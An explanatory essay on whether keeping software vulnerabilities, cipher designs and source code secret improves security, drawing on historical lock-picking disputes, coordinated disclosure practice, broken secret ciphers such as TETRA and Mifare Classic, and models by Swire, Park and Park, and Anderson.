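# Security through obscurity versus disclosure: does restricting knowledge of software vulnerabilities improve security?

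## What can be kept secret, and from whom

People who protect computers have long disagreed about whether keeping vulnerabilities secret helps them. A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the system's owner did not permit, such as read another customer's records. The international public CVE list, which gives each known vulnerability an identifier and a date, grew by 89,749 records between January and October 2026. That is more than twice the figure for the same months of 2025, according to *SoK*, a survey of what AI systems can do in this field (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

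Someone who finds a software vulnerability has to decide whom to tell. Some argue that keeping it secret limits how many people can exploit it. Others argue that attackers will learn about it anyway, and that secrecy leaves users unprotected and lets vendors delay fixing it. Critics of secrecy use the dismissive term *security through obscurity* for relying on attackers not to know how a system works or where it is weak.

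### The locksmiths' quarrel

Locksmiths argued about whether to disclose weaknesses a century before programmers did. At the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs told a party of scientists that every English lock made up to then was easy to pick. That July, in front of eleven witnesses, he opened a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in 25 minutes. He then opened a padlock that the Bramah firm had displayed in its shop window for years, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. This took him 51 hours, spread over sixteen days.

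Two years later, Hobbs and Dodd explained the methods in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), with drawings of the tools. They rejected as a fallacy the objection that open discussion of lock-picking "offers a premium for dishonesty". "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and had known about picking long before locksmiths discussed it. Honest owners had not known, so they could hardly protect themselves. Hobbs and Dodd added that criticism makes inventors build better locks. In a chapter on locks in a French treatise published in 1767, the naturalist Réaumur asked whether his explanations would teach thieves, and gave much the same reply, that thieves were the greater masters of the art.

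The best argument against disclosure came from a writer in *Frazer's Magazine* in November 1852, whom Hobbs and Dodd quote at length. He pointed out that the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had described the method nearly twenty years earlier, but that fortunately very few people knew it until Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". Both sides agreed that the method was already in print but disagreed about whether thieves knew it, and neither could count how many did.

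The record supports Hobbs's claim that exposure improves locks. Chubb added teeth and notches that blocked his technique, and Bramah wrote that it had corrected the defects he exploited. Years earlier, a man had advertised that he would open Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys, and one of the firm's employees devised a countermeasure within days or weeks. But these improvements went into new locks. The padlock Hobbs opened was about forty years old, and anyone with a lock of that age had to buy a new one to benefit.

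### The life of a flaw

Software makers can repair what they have already sold, which changes the argument about secrecy a good deal. In an invented example, a company sells hospitals a mail server that each hospital runs on its own machines. The company is the *vendor* and is responsible for fixing the program; in an open-source project, the *maintainers* do that job. The *finder* is whoever discovers a flaw in the server, whether a person, a team or an AI system. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it. An *exploit* is a program or input that makes use of the flaw.

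| Date | What happens | Who knows of the flaw | Who could attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A programmer leaves out a check, and the company ships the program | Nobody | Nobody, until somebody notices |
| January 2026 | A researcher finds the flaw | The researcher | The researcher, and any criminal or spy who has found it separately |
| February | She reports it to the company | The researcher and a few employees | The same people, and anyone who gets hold of the report |
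| 1 May | The company releases a patch | Also anyone who compares the new version with the old | Also those who make that comparison, against hospitals without the patch |
| 8 May | The company publishes a description | Everyone who cares to read it | Anyone able to build or obtain an exploit, against the same hospitals |
| May to December | Hospitals install the patch one by one | The same | The same people, against fewer and fewer hospitals |

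The threat from a software flaw can change with who knows about it, even when the flaw itself stays the same. *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020), a study of packages that JavaScript programmers share, rates the threat as quite low while a flaw is unnoticed and high once the flaw is public but has no fix.

If a criminal finds the flaw before the researcher does, the hospitals face a *zero-day*, a vulnerability for which no patch exists yet, especially one that attackers already use. Such attacks can last a long time. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone published them. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days. The sample is small and excludes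 attacks that nobody noticed.

The researcher in the example chose *coordinated disclosure*. She told the vendor privately and planned to publish once there was a fix or a deadline had passed, commonly 90 days. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes this as the de facto practice today. She could instead have published the details to everyone at once (*full disclosure*) or kept them to herself with no plan to publish (*non-disclosure*). The agreed period of silence, here from February to May, is called an *embargo*.

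The table gives the patch and its installation separate rows because months can pass between them. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that helps finders and vendors coordinate, also separates them, because customers who run the software themselves normally can't install a fix until they hear about it, so somebody must tell the public. When the vendor runs the software for them, as with web mail, the vendor can repair every copy without telling anyone. CERT/CC also distinguishes an exploit that someone has published from an attack that someone has observed. Attackers prefer to go unseen, so a private exploit usually comes to light only when one of those two things happens.

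Real flaws do not always follow the order in the table. In the cases that *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reconstructed, the fix came before disclosure about 86% of the time and after it about 6% of the time; about 2% had no fix. Public records lack much of the sequence for flaws that attackers are known to have used. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for dates on 3,758 of these flaws and could date the disclosure for 98%, a patch for 15.7%, and the report to the vendor for none. Evidence about what happens during the embargo therefore comes from much smaller samples than evidence about what happens after publication.

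### Four things to hide

Talk of "secrecy" tends to run together four different things:

- the design of a system, including its source code, the text that programmers write;
- a particular flaw in it;
- an exploit for that flaw;
- a tool that finds flaws.

Flaws, exploits, flaw-finding tools and product designs differ in how much they help an attacker. A flaw affects one program, or a family of programs that share code, and becomes less useful to attackers as users install the patch. An exploit mostly saves work for attackers who already know of the flaw. A tool can find flaws in thousands of programs, and stays just as useful after any one of them is patched. Once a design is known, its secrecy is hard to restore, because changing the design may mean rebuilding the product.

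Most people in the field want some kinds of information about software kept secret and others made public, and this is consistent. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, publish all of its source code, but in October 2026 a serious PHP flaw was under embargo. The embargo did not hold very well. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported the flaw within six weeks and that attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. Microsoft, by contrast, keeps most of the Windows source code secret but publishes dated notices of the flaws it has fixed.

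Locksmiths also combined disclosure with secrecy. When a locksmith named Garbutt tried to pick the lock Hobbs was selling in 1851, Hobbs let him see it in pieces and lent him a similar one to study. Hobbs hid only the arrangement of the key, and after thirty days Garbutt returned the lock unopened. This is close to what cryptographers later called Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Another inventor, E. B. Denison, let Hobbs and Dodd print a full description of his lock but held back one extra device, meant to stop unusually dexterous thieves. He would explain it only to manufacturers, in private.

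Peter Swire (2001), a law professor, finds the same division in software in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, where owners hide their passwords but the structure of the programs is widely known. Swire later wrote that disclosure "cannot both help and hurt security". Byrden (2004), a reader, objected in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* that advocates of disclosure do not recommend disclosing everything.

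The newest object of secrecy is the AI tool that finds vulnerabilities. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and it gave access only to selected partners. This is a *restricted release*, in which the developer gives a model, or its unfiltered abilities, only to approved users. Anthropic restricts the tool but has been reporting the flaws to the maintainers who can fix them. A company that releases an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, gives everyone the tool, whatever its policy on publishing individual flaws.

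Ideally, keeping a vulnerability secret would exclude only attackers, but that is rarely possible. An embargo withholds the information from hospitals as well as criminals. Non-disclosure also excludes the vendor, so no repair begins. Restricted release excludes independent researchers who would have reported what they found.

### The delay comparison

Swire tried to explain why computer security experts say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his 2004 article, presents his answer as a grid of how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The model favors disclosure when it mainly helps defenders, which is the assumption behind open-source software. It favors secrecy when disclosure mainly helps attackers, as with the location of an army's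 minefields. An army can tell its own soldiers and order them to act, but a vendor with millions of unknown customers usually cannot reach them without also reaching the attackers.

Swire also argues that secrecy becomes less effective as attacks are repeated. A covered pit on a path works well against the first trespasser but badly against the tenth, because trespassers learn and talk to each other. An attacker can often probe a program repeatedly with little effort, so secrecy loses its effectiveness faster in software than on a battlefield.

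Most of the arguments in this dispute depend on whether secrecy delays attackers more than it delays defenders. A hospital, for example, is exposed from the day attackers are ready until the day it is safe. If secrecy delays the attackers by *a* days and the hospital's protection by *d* days, the exposure changes by *d* − *a* days, so secrecy helps when *a* is larger than *d* and does harm when it is smaller.

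Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the researcher publishes at once. Attackers have an exploit by day 5, the alarmed vendor releases a patch on day 30, and a hospital installs it on day 90, so the hospital is exposed for 85 days. Now suppose she reports the vulnerability privately, and the vendor publishes it along with a patch on day 90. Attackers have an exploit by day 95, and the hospital installs the patch on day 150, again 60 days after the patch's release, so it is exposed for 55 days. The hospital's exposure is 30 days shorter because secrecy delays the attackers by 90 days and the hospital's fix by only 60.

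But suppose a spy agency already knew about the flaw on day 0. Secrecy does not delay the agency, and the hospital's exposure to it rises from 90 days to 150. The first calculation also ignores a way publication could have helped, since a hospital that hears of the flaw on day 1 can switch the server off and wait. This is one of the better arguments for full disclosure, though it depends on the hospital being able to do without its mail.

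Days are a crude measure, because one spy agency that has a secret exploit for a year may do less damage than ten thousand criminals who have a public one for a week. The sum also covers only one flaw at a time, so it leaves out *depletion*, a lasting fall in the number of flaws left to find. Still, it shows which facts matter, and there are rough figures for them.

**Who already knows.** The US government's cybersecurity agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Lbath and colleagues find that, each year, 24 to 30% of the vulnerabilities listed within 90 days of their CVE record were in the catalogue on or before the day of that record. Withholding information about those flaws would not have hidden them from the attackers already using them. The catalogue covers only flaws known to have been attacked, so this share is weak evidence about other vulnerabilities.

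A second party may independently find a vulnerability that is being kept secret, which is called *rediscovery*. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate from the research institute RAND that others find about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At a steady rate, that would be about 1.4% over a 90-day embargo, which suggests that waiting carries little risk. But the estimate predates AI systems that find flaws, and Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

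The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes finders' reports to vendors, gives vendors 120 days to fix the flaws. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, the median time from report to release for the flaws that vendors fixed was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors may be working to the deadline. Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days to handle outside reports in 2026.

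Installing the patch is often the slowest step. In large organisations, a patch for programs on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Attackers are quicker. Among flaws that the US agency lists within 90 days of their CVE record, the median gap between record and listing has been 2 to 5 days every year since 2022.

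## Secret designs and Kerckhoffs's principle

A manufacturer that keeps a product's design secret still has to put that design into every copy it sells. Armies had this problem before software companies did, because many officers needed the army's cipher and the enemy could capture any of them. The solution was to build the cipher so that only a small part of it, the *key*, had to stay secret. A key is a word or number that determines how the cipher scrambles a message.

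### The enemy knows the system

In his January 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. Under the second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, the system "must not require secrecy" and must be one that can be "stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (translation from Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*).

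The third requirement is that users can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget the part about changing keys, though the principle depends on it. An army that loses a key can issue another, but if it loses a secret design, it has to invent a new one, manufacture it, deliver it and retrain everybody. Until then, all its messages are at risk because all its devices share the design.

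Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of tables, codebooks and machines, and he called the need for it the main defect of the systems of his day. He argued that even without a traitor, if too many people carried a codebook, the enemy might capture it in any engagement that one of them took part in. During Napoleon's war in Spain, he wrote, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French general Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida. The need for secrecy also made ciphers less useful, since it mostly confined them to commanders-in-chief. Kerckhoffs thought it essential that keys could be changed, but warned that armies could not count on managing to change them in a long campaign.

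In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon stated the principle as an assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He adopted it partly to make the mathematics tractable. He also defended it as pessimistic and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run, because users must expect somebody to discover their system eventually.

Shannon considered the objection that a codebreaker often does not know which type of cipher he is facing. He answered by counting the choice of cipher as part of the key, which makes it possible to measure how much security a secret design adds. If the enemy thinks three types equally likely, hiding the choice triples the possibilities, which is the same as adding about 1.6 bits to the key (each bit doubles the number of keys). Hiding a choice among a million equally likely designs would add about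 20 bits. But a designer can get the same 20 bits from a longer key, and can replace the key if it leaks.

Kerckhoffs's second requirement is that a cipher remain secure even if an enemy learns its design. This does not imply that publishing a design makes it safer, and an agency can meet the requirement while keeping its ciphers secret, as governments often do with those that protect classified information. Publication improves a design only if competent readers report its faults and the owner fixes them.

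Kerckhoffs did believe in openness, but he argued for it separately. He wanted military schools to teach the army's cipher openly, with students free to describe it to anyone and neighbouring countries free to copy it. He thought officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that give keys away. He had reason to worry about French ciphers. During the Russo-Turkish war, the French war minister received a coded dispatch while the official in charge of ciphers was away, and the minister's son, a staff officer, read it within hours without the key.

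*Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002), a short draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, extended the argument from ciphers to software and hardware. Bellovin and Bush argued that hiding a vulnerability makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. Their example was a way of breaking into computers using the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into internet addresses. Security professionals kept quiet about it, and Bellovin and Bush believed that, as a result, attackers knew of the problem long before most defenders did and cryptographic protection for DNS was probably delayed. One case is weak evidence for such a general rule. Bellovin and Bush also accepted some secrecy, approving of a short early warning to manufacturers.

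### Secret ciphers that came out

GSM mobile phone networks, which opened from 1991, encrypted calls with a cipher called A5/1. Its designers had finished it in 1987, and the industry kept it secret. An outline leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno and colleagues recovered the full design from a handset. In *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC*, Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner (2000) then showed that a personal computer could find the key in about a second, given a large one-off computation beforehand and the cipher's output from two minutes of a call. Some networks were still using A5/1 more than a decade later.

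The Mifare Classic, a contactless card that went on sale in the mid-1990s, served as a door pass in many offices and as a transport ticket in several cities, including London. Its cipher stayed secret for about a dozen years. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz described part of it in December 2007, after photographing the layers of a chip, and in March 2008 a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands announced that it had worked out the cipher too. The manufacturer, NXP, asked a Dutch court to stop the group from publishing. The court refused in July 2008, citing freedom of expression. It reasoned that any damage would come from NXP's making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article. The article, *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia and colleagues, 2008), appeared that autumn and showed that an ordinary computer could recover the secret key in under a second after one or two exchanges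 with a genuine reader, which is enough to clone a card.

Police forces in many countries use a radio standard called TETRA, as do railways, ports and power companies. The European standards institute ETSI adopted it in 1995 and published most of the specification, but showed the four encryption algorithms, TEA1 to TEA4, only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted three of the four from a Motorola radio and its software and published them. Midnight Blue, the security firm where they work, began the project in January 2021, told the Dutch authorities that December and released the technical details in August 2023.

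The algorithms stayed secret from the public for 28 years, but others had them earlier. After extracting the algorithms, Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum group had noticed the same weakness in TEA1 and did not intend to publish it.

TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits, so an attacker has to search only 2³² keys, about 4.3 billion. A machine that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in about four seconds. The same machine would need about 38 million years to try every 80-bit key, which is the length customers thought they had. The table gives the time to try every key at that speed.

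| Effective key length | Where it occurs | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | TETRA's TEA1 | 4 seconds |
| 48 bits | Mifare Classic | 3.3 days |
| 54 bits | A5/1 in many early networks, which set ten bits to zero | 7 months |
| 56 bits | A TETRA end-to-end cipher examined in 2025 | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | A5/1 as designed | 585 years |
| 80 bits | TEA1 as advertised | 38 million years |

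These are upper limits, because the attacks on A5/1 and Mifare Classic exploited flaws in the ciphers and were far faster than trying every key. TEA1 could be broken by trying every key, which took a single graphics card 52 seconds.

In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, said the designers shortened TEA1's key because export rules would otherwise have kept the cipher out of many countries. He said ETSI kept the algorithms private because governments strongly recommended it, and he thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue answered claims of this kind by running the attack on a laptop from 1998. An ETSI spokeswoman said manufacturers knew about the short key and could have told their customers. But TEA1 was sold as an 80-bit cipher, and a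 power company had no way to check the key length for itself.

Murgatroyd's best point was that the other flaws were in the protocol, the rules by which radios and base stations communicate, which had always been public. One of these flaws lets an attacker decrypt traffic whichever cipher a network uses. Meijer and colleagues agree that somebody could have found it without seeing the secret algorithms, and they suspect, perhaps rightly, that the closed nature of TETRA's security discouraged researchers. Still, the protocol specification was public for more than twenty years and no one publicly reported the flaw, so publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will examine it.

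There is also no good record of whether anyone exploited these flaws. Murgatroyd knew of no attacks on TETRA. Midnight Blue had no hard evidence of attacks that used its findings, but pointed out that eavesdropping that exploits TEA1 is impossible to detect.

Once the algorithms were public, others could check them. TEA3 contains a substitution table that gives the same output for two different inputs, which cryptographers normally avoid. British government cryptographers told Murgatroyd that this did no harm. That will not reassure people who suspect governments of weakening ciphers, but Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Bochum, also examined the table and could not see a way to exploit it.

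Repairing TEA1 is much harder than changing a key. Meijer and colleagues say that no fix would be compatible with existing radios. A network that switches to another cipher must replace or update every device, and it cannot securely run both ciphers in the meantime. They expect the switch to be infeasible in many places. ETSI had replacement algorithms ready in 2023 and at first kept those secret too. It decided to publish the details of its algorithms only after the reverse engineering, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

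Meanwhile, both Murgatroyd and Midnight Blue advised users who needed more protection to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer running from one radio to the other. The same three researchers then examined that layer and presented six new flaws in August 2025, as The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reported. The most serious, according to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*, was that one version of the end-to-end encryption cuts the strength of AES-128 from 128 bits to 56. AES is public and cryptographers have studied it for decades, but that didn't help customers who could not see how the product used it. Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* notes that ETSI had endorsed the solution. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* reported that the researchers also judged the fix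 for one of the 2023 flaws insufficient.

Midnight Blue's list of broken secret ciphers also includes those for satellite phones, cordless phones and mobile data. The list is strong evidence that a design doesn't stay secret once it is distributed in millions of devices, but weaker evidence that secrecy makes ciphers bad. Midnight Blue blames export controls for most of the deliberate weakening, and secrecy kept customers from noticing it. The list also leaves out any secret cipher that nobody has extracted, or that somebody extracted and found to be sound.

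### Who examines a closed system

Nobody can observe how many attacks a closed system would have suffered if it had been open, which is one reason to use theoretical models. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model how people who look for flaws choose which systems to examine. They wrote the paper partly because AI companies now use similar arguments to justify keeping their AI models secret.

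The model has two kinds of hacker. Good ones report what they find, and bad ones exploit or sell it. Anyone can examine an open system at no cost, while a closed one takes money or effort to get into. When several hackers examine the same system, the chance that hacker *i* finds the first flaw is

*p*ᵢ = *w*(*s*ᵢ) / [*w*(*s*₁) + … + *w*(*s*ₙ)],

where *s* is a hacker's skill and *w* is a weight that rises with skill. Each newcomer therefore lowers everybody else's chances. Hackers choose the system with the best expected reward after costs, and bad hackers tend to have more to gain, since a criminal can earn much more from a flaw than a company pays for a report.

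Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 3 to an honest researcher, and that examining the closed system costs 4. The researcher would lose 1 even if she were certain to find the flaw first, so she works on the open system. The criminal could make 6, so only criminals search the closed system and find its flaws.

Park and Park let rewards vary from person to person, so some honest researchers examine closed systems, but relatively few. They prove that, with enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to win the race for a closed system than for an open one. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no hacker would gain by choosing differently. The number of hackers need not be very large. If five people on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%.

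The model predicts that closing a system delays the people who would report flaws more than the people who would exploit them. This result assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free, and Park and Park acknowledge that the proof does not immediately carry over if everyone has to pay a little. They also assume that good and bad hackers have the same range of skill, and they measure who finds a flaw first, not how much damage follows.

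### Obscurity as an added layer

Few defenders of obscurity would use it in place of a key. They argue that hiding some details of an already secure system makes it harder to attack. In Swire's model, which he illustrates with a covered pit, hiding something is more useful when it works well the first time, few attacks follow, attackers learn and share little, and the defender can easily change what is hidden.

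A cipher inside a police radio is poorly suited to secrecy by nearly all of these criteria. Attackers can take a radio home and work on it for as long as they like, others can use what one attacker discovers, and the owner can't easily change the cipher. The positions of a bank's alarms are better suited to secrecy, because a burglar may get only one attempt and the bank can move the alarms.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, gives a more theoretical defence. He observes that modern cryptographers assume an attacker has limited computing power but will find any efficient attack that exists. Pavlovic asks why attackers should have unlimited ingenuity when they don't have unlimited computers. His example is a system that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. Most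 computer scientists believe the conjecture. An attack on the system may well exist, but in 2011 the best mathematicians had spent years failing to find the proof. Pavlovic jokes that the system could safely guard a million-dollar bank account, because the proof would earn its finder a prize of the same size.

This argument is ingenious, but it doesn't support secret designs. Pavlovic concedes that reverse engineering is usually easy and assumes that the attacker can read the system's code. Only the attack itself remains hidden, and the defender doesn't know it either. He proposes measuring how much work it takes to derive an attack from a design, but leaves open how to build systems that make this difficult.

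Pavlovic also describes a game in which two players push against each other's borders. A defender who only guards the border has to guard all of it, while the attacker can choose the weakest point. By giving up a little ground as bait, the defender can watch how the attacker moves and win in the long run. The game assumes that the attacker keeps taking the bait and that the defender has ground to spare. Pavlovic admits the model is crude, but defenders use the idea when they set up decoys, which are machines that look valuable but exist only to attract intruders.

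In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues (2021) had more than 130 professional security testers try to break into practice networks, some of which contained decoys. They warned some of the testers that there might be deception. The decoys had the most effect on testers who had been warned. So a defender could reveal that it uses decoys and keep secret only which machines are decoys, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

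A simpler measure is to move a service to an unusual port. Ports are numbers that identify which program a connection is meant for, and remote logins normally use port 22. Daniel Miessler, a security writer who defends obscurity as a layer, opened port 24 on his server alongside port 22 for a weekend. He counted more than 18,000 connections to port 22 and five to port 24. This was only one server, and he counted connections, not break-ins. Most of the connections probably came from automated programs that try only the usual port. Someone who wanted to get into that particular server could check the other ports.

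Obscurity can still be useful when attackers are not very capable. Pavlovic mentions child-proof locks, which have no key and rely on toddlers not working out the mechanism. He also mentions DVDs, which have to contain the key needed to play them. Hiding the key stopped most people from copying films until somebody reverse-engineered the system. After that, people who lacked the skill to do this themselves could use software to copy films.

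Obscurity does little harm when it hides a detail specific to one organisation. A company that moves its login port does not stop outside researchers from examining the login program, which thousands of other organisations also use, but hiding the program's design would stop them.

### Passwords, memory layouts and web addresses

Defining security through obscurity as relying on a secret is too broad, because it would include every password. Petitcolas reads Kerckhoffs more generally, as saying that secrets should be few and easy to replace. Together with Shannon's way of counting possibilities, this gives a workable test for a secret: how many possibilities an attacker has to try, whether one discovery exposes everybody, and whether the owner can change the secret after a leak.

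Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a well-chosen user password is an acceptable secret because it is hard to guess, opens one account and takes a minute to change. A factory password shared by every router of a given model is not acceptable, because it is really part of the design. Anyone who learns it from one router can try it on all the others.

Randomised memory layout is harder to classify because at first it looks like pure concealment. Attacks often depend on knowing where parts of a program are in memory, so operating systems place those parts at random. The method is public, but the arrangement is secret and can change when the program restarts, so it works as a key, though sometimes a short one. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham and colleagues (2004) found that a protected 32-bit system had only about 16 bits of randomness, or 65,536 arrangements, and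 that their attack succeeded in 216 seconds on average. Newer 64-bit systems have room for many more arrangements.

A hidden web address can be mere obscurity or can work like a secret key. A post on the security site Securosis describes a hypothetical employee who leaves the office webcam without a password, assuming no one will ever find its address, and then learns that Google has found it. An address made of ordinary words is easier to guess because there are few possibilities. A link to a shared document may contain 128 random bits, which nobody could guess in a realistic amount of time. But even these links can leak, because browsers save addresses in their history, servers record them in logs and people forward them in emails. The owner can cancel a leaked link and issue a new one, but until then it works for anyone who has it.

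## Open and closed source code

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions that are much harder to read. A vendor that ships only the compiled version keeps part of the design secret. An open-source project publishes the source code, so anyone can search it for flaws to report or exploit.

### Many eyes

In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Raymond argued that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will notice almost any problem quickly and somebody will see how to fix it.

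Raymond was writing about bugs in general, most of which annoy somebody. A security flaw can sit in a program for years without troubling any user, because it often takes effect only when someone sends input that no ordinary user would send, so somebody has to look for it. In *Opening the Open Source Debate* (2002), a paper for an American think tank, Kenneth Brown objected that hackers can also study public code closely.

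### Anderson's equivalence result

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued that access to source code helps both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities, and that under certain assumptions the two effects cancel exactly. He had first presented the result in 2002.

The proof starts from how slowly testing improves a large program. Suppose an hour of random testing triggers flaw *i* with a small probability *E*ᵢ. The chance that the flaw is still there after *t* hours is about exp(−*E*ᵢ*t*). If the vendor fixes each flaw as soon as a test reveals it, the next hour of testing will trigger flaws at the rate

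*E*(*t*) = *E*₁ exp(−*E*₁*t*) + *E*₂ exp(−*E*₂*t*) + …

An easy flaw adds little to this sum, because testers have probably removed it already. A very hard flaw also adds little, because hardly any test triggers it. The flaws that matter most are those that take about *t* hours to find, and each of them adds about 0.37/*t*. Now suppose the flaws cover a wide range of difficulty evenly, so that about as many take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as take 1,000 to 10,000. Then the number of flaws near the peak stays roughly constant as testing goes on, and

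*E*(*t*) ≈ *K*/*t*,

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate. Anderson borrows an argument from statistical mechanics to explain why a large, well-tested program should have roughly this mix of flaws.

Suppose that hiding the source makes everyone's search for flaws λ times slower. After *t* hours, the defenders have done only *t*/λ hours of effective testing, so more flaws remain, and the attackers' success rate per effective hour is *K*/(*t*/λ) = λ*K*/*t*. But attackers get only 1/λ effective hours from each hour they work, so their success rate per hour worked is (1/λ) × λ*K*/*t* = *K*/*t*, the same as for the open program.

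Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. The table uses λ = 4 and invented values of *K* = 100 and *t* = 10,000 hours.

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing by defenders | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Effective hours of testing | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Flaws found per effective hour of attack | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Effective hours in each hour of attack | 1 | 0.25 |
| Flaws found per hour of attack | 0.01 | 0.01 |

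### What breaks the symmetry

The result requires many independent flaws, which people discover at random and vendors fix immediately. Anderson did not think real software met these conditions, and he wanted the theorem to draw attention to the ways it doesn't.

One obvious departure is that a closed vendor's own staff can read the source. Suppose they test for *V* hours and honest outsiders test for *H* hours. If the code is open, all these hours count in full and attackers succeed at the rate *K*/(*V* + *H*). If it is closed, only outsiders, including attackers, slow down, and the attackers' rate falls to *K*/(λ*V* + *H*). With 5,000 hours from each group and the same *K* and λ as before, closing the code cuts the rate from 0.01 to 0.004.

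In this example, the open program is safer only if publishing the code attracts more than (λ − 1)*V*, or 15,000, extra hours of honest searching. Anderson expected the staff's advantage to be negligible for a big commercial product, because dozens of employees test it and then tens of thousands of outsiders do. That seems optimistic for security flaws, since most people who try a new product are not attacking it.

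Vendors also fail to fix bugs that people report. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported them. He and his colleagues once gave a vendor advance notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame. Testing that doesn't lead to a fix adds nothing to *t*. Users of an open source program can at least write their own fix, if they know how.

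Anderson and Moore point out that developers get no reward for strengthening their code because most customers can't judge how secure it is (reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007). Publishing the source at least lets an expert check it for customers.

Flaws can also be related. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had been around for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry took notice of them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more. The earlier lack of known attacks had been very weak evidence that the processors were secure.

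Even a very large group of honest readers may not be enough, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is roughly one in a thousand.

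### Comparisons of real programs

Researchers usually compare open and closed programs by counting published flaws. This is a poor measure of security, since a low count can mean that a program is sound or that nobody has looked for flaws. A vendor of closed source software can also fix a flaw without announcing it.

Anderson made a rough comparison of Windows and Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, but Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, who should have given it far more testing. He inferred that Linux compensated for its smaller user base with better code or more effective testing.

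In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), Guido Schryen made a more careful comparison of 17 widely used programs, including rivals such as Internet Explorer and Firefox. He found no significant difference in the severity of flaws between open and closed source programs. How well vendors patched depended on the vendor's or project's policy, not on whether its code was open. The sample was small, and Schryen could count only flaws that somebody had found and published.

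Other studies found differences in speed. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that open-source vendors released patches sooner than closed-source vendors. *An Empirical Analysis of Exploitation Attempts Based on Vulnerabilities in Open Source Software* (Ransbotham, 2010) analysed two years of alerts from intrusion-detection systems and found that attackers were more likely to exploit published flaws in open-source programs than in closed-source ones, and did so earlier. These findings fit Anderson's view that openness speeds up both attackers and defenders, though neither study measured which side benefited more.

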